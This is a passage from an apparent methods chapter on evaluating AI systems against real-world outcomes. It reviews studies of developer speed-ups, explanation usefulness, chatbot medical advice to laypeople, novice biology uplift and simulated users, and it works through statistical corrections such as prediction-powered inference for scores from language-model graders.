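An employer may care less about whether an agent can finish an issue alone than about how much time it saves developers. METR first tested this between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. According to the Complex Systems podcast episode *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, forecasts before the trial were for time savings of 24% to 40%, and the developers still believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster.

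The best models of the time could resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified by themselves. METR thinks its maintainer study makes the slowdown slightly less surprising, because a patch that passes tests may still need a lot of work. That is plausible, but the trial measured people working with AI, and we can't tell from it how much of the extra time they spent repairing patches.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. It estimated that the original developers took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks on which METR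 had forbidden AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI probably helped most, and METR thinks the true time saving was likely larger. Lower pay may have made this problem worse. Participants who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task took.

Asking developers avoids these problems but relies on beliefs that the first trial found to be wrong. In a survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI made their work twice as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times as valuable a year earlier. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the first trial.

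The newest result, in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), comes from a pilot with a different design. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Since everyone did the same task, nobody could hold back the tasks that suited AI best. But the fixed task is a surrogate for the varied work that researchers do, and a script with a measurable running time may suit AI unusually well. The pilot also compared two models with each other, so it doesn't measure how much time either saves compared with working without AI.

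An accurate measure of time saved on coding can still leave out part of what an employer wants to know. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but software output didn't rise to match. With AI agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so code review became the bottleneck. A test of how fast someone writes code wouldn't detect this bottleneck, because no colleague has to approve the code.

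### Explanations of AI decisions

Researchers who study explanations of AI decisions were arguing about replaced tasks well before coding agents existed. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted the ways of evaluating such explanations into three grades:

- *Application-grounded* evaluation uses real users and their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses.
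- *Human-grounded* evaluation uses people, often without expert knowledge, and a simplified task.
- *Functionally grounded* evaluation uses no people and scores the explanation with a formula, for example by how few features it mentions.

A common simplified task is *forward simulation*, in which a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts what the AI will decide. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought formulas were most suitable for types of explanation that experiments with people had already validated. They left open which proxies suit which real applications. They suggested building a large table of how well each method helps with each real task, although every cell would need its own expensive experiment.

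*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a simplified task with a more realistic one. Both used the same 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time. Participants saw two kinds of explanation for its judgements, one that showed four similar meals and one that listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

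In the proxy task, 183 people knew the true fat content and had to predict the AI's decision. In the actual task, people judged the fat content themselves with help from the AI's recommendation. Of the 102 people in this second experiment, 65 saw explanations and the rest were in comparison groups.

| | Proxy task: similar meals | Proxy task: ingredients | Actual task: similar meals | Actual task: ingredients |
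|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

A designer who relied on the proxy task would have wrongly expected users to prefer the similar meals and to cope equally well with the AI's mistakes under either kind of explanation. But overall accuracy was about the same for both kinds in each experiment, so the evidence for a reversal is limited to trust and preference. In the actual task, people also preferred the explanations that left them worse at spotting errors, which makes preference a poor surrogate for accuracy.

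Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the proxy task forces people to study the explanation, because they can't predict the AI's decision without it, while someone judging a meal can accept the recommendation without studying it. A small further study fits this account. When 11 people did the actual task while thinking aloud, which also makes people pay attention, eight preferred the similar meals, as in the proxy task.

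The team repeated both main experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. But the "actual" task still used paid online workers, photographs and a simulated AI, so it was closer to real use than the proxy task but still not real use.

A later study of professional fraud analysts went further, though it isn't a replication of the food experiments. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated an earlier experiment with the same three analysts but made it more like their job. The earlier experiment used equal numbers of fraudulent and honest transactions, scored the analysts on accuracy, and let them only approve or decline each one. The new one used the real fraud rate of 15%, let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, and measured the revenue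 lost through wrong decisions.

In the earlier experiment, explanations recovered much of the accuracy that analysts lost when they saw the AI's risk score. In the new one, explanations brought no significant improvement over the score alone and raised the average decision time from 51 seconds to between 58 and 67 seconds. The choice of measure also mattered. Showing the risk score raised accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2%, but it mostly prevented the less expensive kind of mistake, so lost revenue fell only from 9.5% to 8.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so their study can't show which change removed the benefit of explanations, and three analysts are too few to represent the profession.

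In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations that score higher on a correctness formula help people understand an AI better. They gave 200 people explanations that pointed to the right part of a graph with 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% accuracy, and asked them to predict the AI's decisions, a task called forward simulation. People did worse at 70% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Small gains on such a formula may therefore make no difference to users. The experiment did not test whether better predictions would lead to better decisions.

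### Ranking systems with a narrow task

METR says it isn't arguing against using benchmarks to compare models. A narrow task can rank systems well even if it leaves out important requirements. If the test rejects no good work, system A is better in use than system B whenever $p_A c_A > p_B c_B$, where $p$ is a system's test score and $c$ is the share of its passes that meet the contract. With test scores of 80% and 60%, A stays ahead as long as its passes meet the contract more than three quarters as often as B's.

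The maintainer study partly supports this argument. METR estimated each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
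| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The tests correctly identified the best of the five models. But GPT-5 came second by the tests and tied for last by the maintainers' standard, probably because of its weak code quality. METR warns that these horizons are unstable because most of the issues are of similar length, so the order in the middle of the table could easily change with more data.

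A narrow task is most likely to rank systems wrongly when they differ mainly in something the task leaves out. In the food experiments, the two kinds of explanation came from equally accurate AIs and led to equal scores on the proxy task. They differed in whether people noticed a bad recommendation, which the proxy task did not require them to do.

### Measuring what the test leaves out

An evaluator can look for both faults by writing down what the target requires and marking what the surrogate checks. For the support assistant, the list might begin like this:

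| Behaviour | Required by the contract | Checked by the test |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no false statement in the first reply | Yes | Yes |
| Answers follow-up questions correctly | Yes | No |
| Issues the refund that the customer is owed | Yes | No |
| Brings in a person when the case needs one | Yes | Only if the first message makes it clear |
| Follows the standard template | No | Yes |

The people who do the work can often point out requirements that the test's designers missed. Maintainers know their project's conventions, and fraud analysts know when they would pass a case to a colleague.

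The company can then measure the missing items together on a small sample. It lets the assistant handle a limited number of live tickets, and experts read whole conversations: 100 in which the first reply passes the test's standard and 100 in which it fails. Suppose 91 of the passes and 10 of the failures meet the full contract. With the test score of 88%, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = 0.88 \times 0.91 + 0.12 \times 0.10 = 0.813.$$

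The 95% interval runs from about 76% to 87%, so the assistant might still meet the 85% contract. Most of the uncertainty comes from the experts having read only 100 passes. If they read 400 and again found that 91% met the contract, the interval would narrow to about 78% to 84%, and the company could conclude that the assistant falls short. Another 1,000 test tickets would narrow the original interval by less than half a point on each side.

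Testing AI systems on whole jobs reduces the need to list every requirement in advance. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents complete freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index first appeared, and that Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%. The judges can reject a drawing for a fault that no checklist included, but their assessment is still a proxy for that of the client who would have paid for the work.

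## When the people are left out or simulated

An archived ticket contains everything the customer eventually told the company. In live use, the assistant has only what the customer chooses to write, and the customer decides what to do with the reply. A customer whose gift card fails because they bought it in another country may not mention where they bought it. If the assistant suggests three possible causes, the customer may act on the wrong one, or decide the assistant is guessing and give up.

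Let $a$ be the share of conversations in which the system gives the right advice, $k$ the share of those in which the person acts on it, and $r$ the share of the other conversations in which the person finds the right answer anyway. The share of people who succeed is then

$$\theta = a\,k + (1-a)\,r.$$

A system might be right 95% of the time when it gets a full description and 70% of the time when customers describe the problem themselves. If 60% of the customers who get the right advice follow it and succeed, and 20% of those who get wrong advice succeed anyway, 48% succeed overall. The 95% from the test isn't used in this calculation. The test also can't show whether the system helps, because that depends on how many of the same people would have succeeded without it. Measuring that requires a control group. Researchers often call the difference in success rates between the groups *uplift*.

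### Medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured most of these quantities in one experiment. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a patient should consider. The researchers then asked 1,298 UK adults to choose a level of care and name the relevant conditions for these scenarios. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website. Each of the four groups completed 600 scenarios.

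The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, without a person in between.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
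| Person chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People with a model chose the right level of care about as often as the control group but were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the people with a model named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

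The first loss occurred because the models often lacked the information they needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the person's first message described only part of the problem, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Even a small omission could change the advice. Two people described the same dangerous headache to GPT-4o, both with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. According to The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache to one of them and recommended rest in a dark room. The other had written that the headache came on "suddenly", and GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room. A doctor would normally ask about such details, since patients may not know which symptoms are important.

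The second loss came when people left out a relevant condition that the model had mentioned. The models mentioned one in about 69% of conversations, and the figures in the table imply that people kept it in at most about half of those. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of the suggestions were relevant. Of the conditions that people then named, 38.7% were relevant, so people were hardly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions. This may be because laypeople find it hard to judge the quality of a chatbot's answers. In a small experiment in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in quality between three chatbots' answers to patients' questions, while ten laypeople rated all three favourably.

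The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and people. An answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the doctors' list. This favours longer answers, and people named only 1.33 conditions on average. But it can't explain why people with a model did worse than the control group, and it doesn't affect the results for level of care, where everyone chose one of five options.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

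Bean and colleagues then checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted these failures. For the first, they picked 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly passed, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people using them did on the matching scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the gap between exam scores and people's success rates, because some scenarios had very few matching questions (six for tinnitus), which made their exam scores imprecise.

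For the second test, GPT-4o played the patient. The researchers gave it the scenario, told it that it had no medical knowledge, and let it consult each of the three models ten times per scenario. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, considerably better than people did. Their answers were also much more uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

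The simulation was also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find hard. In scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher on choosing a level of care, people scored only about two to three points higher. For naming conditions, the two sets of scores showed no relation. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model, and three models are too few to show whether simulated patients can rank models correctly.

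### Newer models and other users

The experiment took place between August and October 2024, and its models are now far behind the best ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether the people using them will too. A model that asked about the missing symptoms and gave one clear recommendation could reduce both losses. More medical knowledge alone could add little, since the three models already averaged 94.9% when naming conditions by themselves.

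Later trials show that people who know the subject can benefit a lot from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases, and those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students probably know better than laypeople which findings to report and which suggestions to reject, but this trial also used different cases from Bean and colleagues' study, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of training. Professionals don't always benefit, and *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* describes the results of early trials with clinicians as divergent.

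Many evaluations of newer models still leave out the patient. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, three models answered questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the best answers, but all three sometimes recommended care that was not urgent enough. The researchers conclude that their results don't show that patients can safely use the models unsupervised.

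### Whether language models help novices with biology

Governments and AI companies worry that language models could help untrained people do dangerous biological work. Researchers have studied this with written tests, with novices at computers and with novices in a laboratory. The models' apparent effect shrinks as the test gets closer to physical work.

The written tests gave the most reason for concern. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties. But experts had written those questions in technical language, and no novice had to come up with the questions or act on the answers.

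Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of computer-based tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for some. In one condition, participants could use several leading language models and the internet. In the other, they could use only the internet. Ten people without a science background alternated between the two conditions, and 47 people with science and programming experience worked in one or the other. The researchers describe novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than threefold, which is still a large effect.

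The novices using models often did worse than the models alone. On one set of molecular biology questions, they scored 25%, while the best model alone scored 49%. They did better than the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, scoring 28% to its 21%. People may add something on open-ended problems, but this is weak evidence because a few participants had found questions from that test posted online.

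Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory. They randomly gave 153 novices internet access alone or internet access plus the leading models of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off. The participants had eight weeks of four-hour sessions and no human guidance. The main outcome was completing three core tasks that together represent a longer workflow. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

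The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was on a basic task that 68.8% completed with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). People with models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the planned comparison.

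### What nine completions can exclude

With only nine completions, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so access to models could have cut the rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. If models had doubled the odds of completion, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

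The trial does rule out the completion rates that many people expected with models. Hong and colleagues planned for rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. Only four of the 77 people with models finished, so a true rate above about 13% is unlikely. This result is for novices who had mid-2025 models and eight weeks to work, so it may not hold for trained biologists or for novices with current models.

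The computer and laboratory results are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Suppose a workflow has three steps and novices get through each of them 40% of the time. If the steps are independent, 6.4% of novices finish. If a model's explanations raise success on the first step to 55% but can't supply the manual skill for the other two, 8.8% finish. In two groups of 76 people each, about five people would finish without the model and seven with it. A model can therefore help a lot with finding information but improve completion of the whole workflow so little that a trial of this size would almost certainly miss the effect.

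The participants' experience fits this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique that is hard to convey in text. The models also gave many wrong answers on one core task, and novices may not have recognised the errors. Some people may have used the models badly, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more didn't do better on the only task where the researchers could check this.

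In a commentary for METR, one of the trial's authors warns that such trials may underestimate what models make possible, because people take time to learn to use them and others may later build better tools around them. But the trial was easier than reality in one respect, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. It cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. No company could repeat it for every release, so the commentary suggests running trials about twice a year to check how informative the cheaper benchmarks are.

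### Language models that play the user

Simulated users, like Nubank's synthetic customers, are a cheaper way to include the user's side of the conversation in a test. A language model plays the customer. It might be given an order number and told to return a pair of shoes, accepting an exchange only if the new pair arrives by Friday. It writes the first message, the agent under test replies, and they continue until the simulated user ends the conversation. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark with airline and retail customers, a program then checks whether the agent left the company's database in the correct state.

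In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people replace the simulated customer on all 165 tasks in τ-bench. The agent, the tasks and the automatic check stayed the same, so differences in success should come from the users. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models as users, succeeding on up to 77.8% of tasks. A simulator that added 14 points would make a support assistant that resolves 74% of live tickets appear to resolve 88%.

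The simulated customers were easier to deal with than people. They tended to give all the relevant details at once and seldom complained when something went wrong. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. In a small experiment, telling a simulator to behave more like the people in the study brought some features of its behaviour closer to theirs but made it less like them overall.

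Researchers have also trained models specifically to imitate users. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes work in which assistants scored substantially lower with such models, and interprets this as exposing weaknesses that cooperative simulators hide. But a bad simulator can also lower scores. In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study, agents did worse with all four specially trained simulators than with people, which the researchers attributed to the simulators' trouble following complex instructions. One simulator sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

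Tests with simulated users can underestimate an agent's success on some tasks and overestimate it on others, and these errors can cancel out in the average. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, chosen so that a GPT-4o agent's success rates with simulated users ranged evenly from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. With people in the United States, the agent averaged 45.2%. But its success rate with people was 30.8% on the tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and only 39.0% on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

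Part of this pattern is probably an artefact, because the researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a one-in-three chance of failing all five ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), so some of the "hardest" tasks would have looked easier in a second round with the same simulator. This artefact can't explain another of their findings, which involved no people. On the full set of retail tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. An assistant whose success rate is close to the one its contract requires could pass or fail depending on which model the evaluator chose as the customer.

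### Customers who differ from one another

The average can also hide which customers a simulator represents badly. Among the American participants in Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 11.7 points across the difficulty levels for the first group and 20.3 for the second. If the support company had promised a minimum success rate for its worst-served customers, a test with one standard simulated customer could miss a violation.

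Giving the simulator a range of personalities may not make simulated users as varied as real people. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients with real people who had the same total score on a questionnaire. Across 17 language models, the real people's answers varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as the simulated patients' answers. More detailed personas, larger models and step-by-step reasoning did not close the gap. Ten thousand simulated conversations may therefore include few of the confused or impatient customers who cause many of an assistant's failures.

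### Lifelike simulators and correct rankings

A simulator that is equally easy on every assistant would still rank them correctly. Developers often check simulators by testing whether people can tell them from real users. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a simulator plays a programmer working with a coding agent. Annotators who compared its conversations with real ones mistook the simulated one for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

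Passing such a check is weak evidence that a simulator ranks systems correctly. In *SimEval-IR*, Zerhoudi (2026) studied simulated users of search systems and found almost no correlation (0.09 across 48 comparisons) between how well a simulator fooled a program trained to spot simulated users and how well it ranked the systems. More specific measures of behaviour, such as how far down the results users clicked, correlated more strongly with ranking quality, at about 0.4 in absolute value.

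The newest comparison also found that the most lifelike simulator wasn't the best at ranking agents. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, used six simulators to replay 351 real sessions in which people had worked with agents on things like web apps and designs. They ranked nine agents by the simulated users' reactions and again by the real users' reactions. The best simulator put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as real users did. The simulator that behaved most like real users overall did so for 26. A difference of four pairs among nine agents could be due to chance, but even the best simulator would sometimes have led a company to choose the wrong agent. The same language model classified the reactions of both real and simulated users, so mistakes it made on both could have inflated the agreement.

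One replay shows how a ranking can go wrong. The simulated user asked two agents for a logo and a banner. One agent delivered the image files, and the other delivered only instructions for making them with another program. The simulated user called both results "perfect". Its messages sounded natural but didn't show that only one agent had done the job.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for a broad comparison of agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, including easy and hard ones from every area, to see whether the ranking holds. The support company could do this with its best few assistants before a live trial. These people would still be role-playing, like those in most of the experiments above. Someone pretending to be owed a refund loses nothing by giving up, and may be more patient or less persistent than a customer who wants the money back.

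## When the grader is a surrogate: correcting automatic scores with human labels

Suppose the support company lets its assistant handle some live traffic and collects 10,000 finished conversations. The tickets, the customers and the order system are all real, so only the grader is still a surrogate. Experts would need months to read every conversation, so a language model marks them instead. It passes 86%, one percentage point more than the contract requires. If experts and the grader both mark a few hundred further conversations, the company can measure how far their verdicts differ and correct the 86%.

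### Correcting for two error rates

A grader can reject good work or pass bad work. Its *sensitivity* is the share of correctly resolved tickets that it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of the other tickets that it fails. Suppose the sensitivity is 95% and the specificity is 60%, so the grader rarely rejects good work but passes two in five of the assistant's failures. If $q_1$ is the sensitivity, $q_0$ the specificity and $\theta$ the contract performance, the grader's pass rate is

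$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, the same equation that estimated how many tickets needed a human in the example of the charge filter:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1} = \frac{0.86 + 0.60 - 1}{0.95 + 0.60 - 1} = 0.836.$$

The assistant resolves 83.6% of tickets, so it breaks its contract even though its raw score was above 85%.

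The denominator, 0.55 here, is called Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad work equally often. Because the correction divides by $J$, a small $J$ enlarges any error in the numerator. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting $J$ with its confidence interval before relying on a corrected score. When Mistral Large marked another model's answers to exam-style questions, $J$ was about 0.40 in mathematics but only 0.09 in biology, where the interval included zero. Dividing by 0.09 makes an error more than ten times as large.

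When an assistant is good, its grader's specificity is hard to measure because there are few failures to measure it on. If experts read 400 conversations and find 64 failures, a specificity estimate of 60% has a standard error of about six points. The corrected score in the example would be 80% if the specificity were 50%, and 86.2% if it were 70%. Ordinary sampling error in the specificity alone could therefore lead the company to the wrong verdict on its contract.

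### Correcting the average difference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid estimating the two rates separately. Their method takes the grader's average on many cases and adds the average difference between the human and automatic verdicts on the labelled cases. Let $f$ be the grader's verdict and $y$ the experts', with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With $N$ cases that only the grader has marked and $n$ that both have marked,

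$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i).$$

If the labelled cases come from the same distribution as the others, the estimate's expected value is $\mathbb{E}[f] + \mathbb{E}[y] - \mathbb{E}[f] = \mathbb{E}[y]$, which is the contract performance, so the grader's errors cancel in expectation, whatever they are. A bad grader makes the confidence interval wider, but the interval still covers the true value as often as it should.

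Suppose the verdicts on 400 labelled tickets are as follows.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 322 | 14 | 336 (84%) |
| Experts fail | 26 | 38 | 64 (16%) |
| Total | 348 (87%) | 52 (13%) | 400 |

The grader passes three percentage points more of these tickets than the experts do, so the estimate is $86 + (84 - 87) = 83\%$. Its variance is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(y - f)}{n} = \frac{0.86 \times 0.14}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.10 - 0.03^2}{400} \approx 0.00026.$$

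The 0.10 is the share of tickets on which the grader and the experts disagree (40 of 400). The standard error is 1.6 points and the 95% interval runs from about 80% to 86%, so the company can't yet tell whether the assistant meets its contract. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 400 labelled tickets. The 400 expert labels alone would have given a slightly wider 95% interval, and the company would have needed about 520 of them to match the precision of 400 labels plus the grader.

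*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) tested corrected confidence intervals on R-Judge, a set of 568 conversations that experts had labelled for whether an assistant's behaviour posed a security risk. The experts found a risk in about 52.5% of conversations, and a language model found one in about 65.5%. The researchers repeatedly hid all but 100 of the expert labels, then estimated the experts' overall rate from those 100 labels and the language model's verdicts. The corrected intervals contained the experts' rate about as often as they should have. Intervals based only on the language model's verdicts almost always missed it, because they were narrow and centred on the wrong value.

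### Choosing how much weight to give the grader

The original method gives the grader's verdicts full weight even if they have little to do with the experts'. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y_n + \lambda\,\big(\bar f_N - \bar f_n\big), \qquad \lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(y, f)}{(1 + n/N)\,\text{Var}(f)}.$$

Here $\bar y_n$ and $\bar f_n$ are the experts' and the grader's averages on the labelled cases, and $\bar f_N$ is the grader's average on the rest. The estimate uses only the experts' labels when $\lambda = 0$ and equals the original estimate when $\lambda = 1$. The variance is smallest at $\lambda^*$, which is 0.63 in the example, so the estimate is $84 + 0.63 \times (86 - 87) = 83.4\%$.

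The same data give quite different precision under each method:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Equivalent number of expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' labels alone | 84.0% | 80.4% to 87.6% | 400 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 82.2% | 77% to 87% | about 190 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 83.0% | 79.8% to 86.2% | about 520 |
| Tuned version | 83.4% | 80.5% to 86.3% | about 610 |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate differs from the earlier 83.6% because it uses the grader's sensitivity (95.8%) and specificity (59.4%) in the 400 tickets. It is less precise than an estimate from the experts' labels alone, because it uses those labels only to estimate the grader's error rates and leaves out the experts' 84% pass rate on a random sample.

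All of these methods still give intervals that include 85%. If the tuned estimate stayed at 83.4% as the sample grew, the company would need about 1,300 labelled tickets to conclude that the assistant falls short of 85%, compared with about 1,900 without the grader.

### Which correction to use

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these corrections mathematically for yes-or-no verdicts. In large samples, tuned prediction-powered inference has the lowest variance that any standard estimator can reach with this kind of data, and a maximum-likelihood estimate matches it. The plain version has a higher variance, and Rogan–Gladen's is higher still unless the grader is perfect.

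The researchers then tried the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was called before. For each of three pairs of models they had between 414 and 494 votes on whose answer was better. They kept a random tenth of the votes as labels and let GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge the remaining comparisons. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals had these average widths:

| Method | Width of the interval, in percentage points |
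|---|---|
| Tuned version or maximum likelihood | 27 to 30 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 35 to 44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 |

In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the interval from uncorrected verdicts never contained the true share of votes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a correction is necessary, but much weaker evidence that the graders were worth using. With 41 to 49 human votes alone, the ordinary formula gives intervals about 23 to 26 points wide, so the tuned version protected the result from the graders' errors but doesn't seem to have reduced the number of human labels needed.

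Rogan–Gladen is still useful under label shift, when the share of failures in the labelled set differs from the share in live traffic. The company could deliberately collect extra failures to measure the grader's specificity, whereas the other methods would require information about how it chose them. But reusing rates measured on one assistant for another is risky, because the grader's rates may differ between the two.

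Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, say the gains from the tuned version are often small in practice, and suggest that one reason is that a grader's accuracy varies across kinds of case. A grader might agree with experts on refunds but tend to pass the wrong replies on billing disputes. If the two patterns cancel, the overall correlation with the experts is zero, so $\lambda^*$ is zero and the grader's verdicts have no effect on the estimate. Xu and Sun use the labelled data to identify the kinds of case where the verdicts are informative, and use the verdicts only on those. The estimate remains unbiased because the same filter applies to the labelled and unlabelled cases. In their simplest mathematical example, where the tuned version gains nothing, the filter reduces the variance by at most 16%.

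### Testing the contract directly

A company may care less about the exact success rate than about whether it can claim that the contract is met. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the largest acceptable failure rate into the largest acceptable rate of failing marks from the grader. In the example, the contract allows 15% failures. The grader fails 59.4% of bad tickets and 4.2% of good ones, so an assistant exactly at the limit would get failing marks on

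$$0.15 \times 59.4\% + 0.85 \times 4.2\% \approx 12.4\%$$

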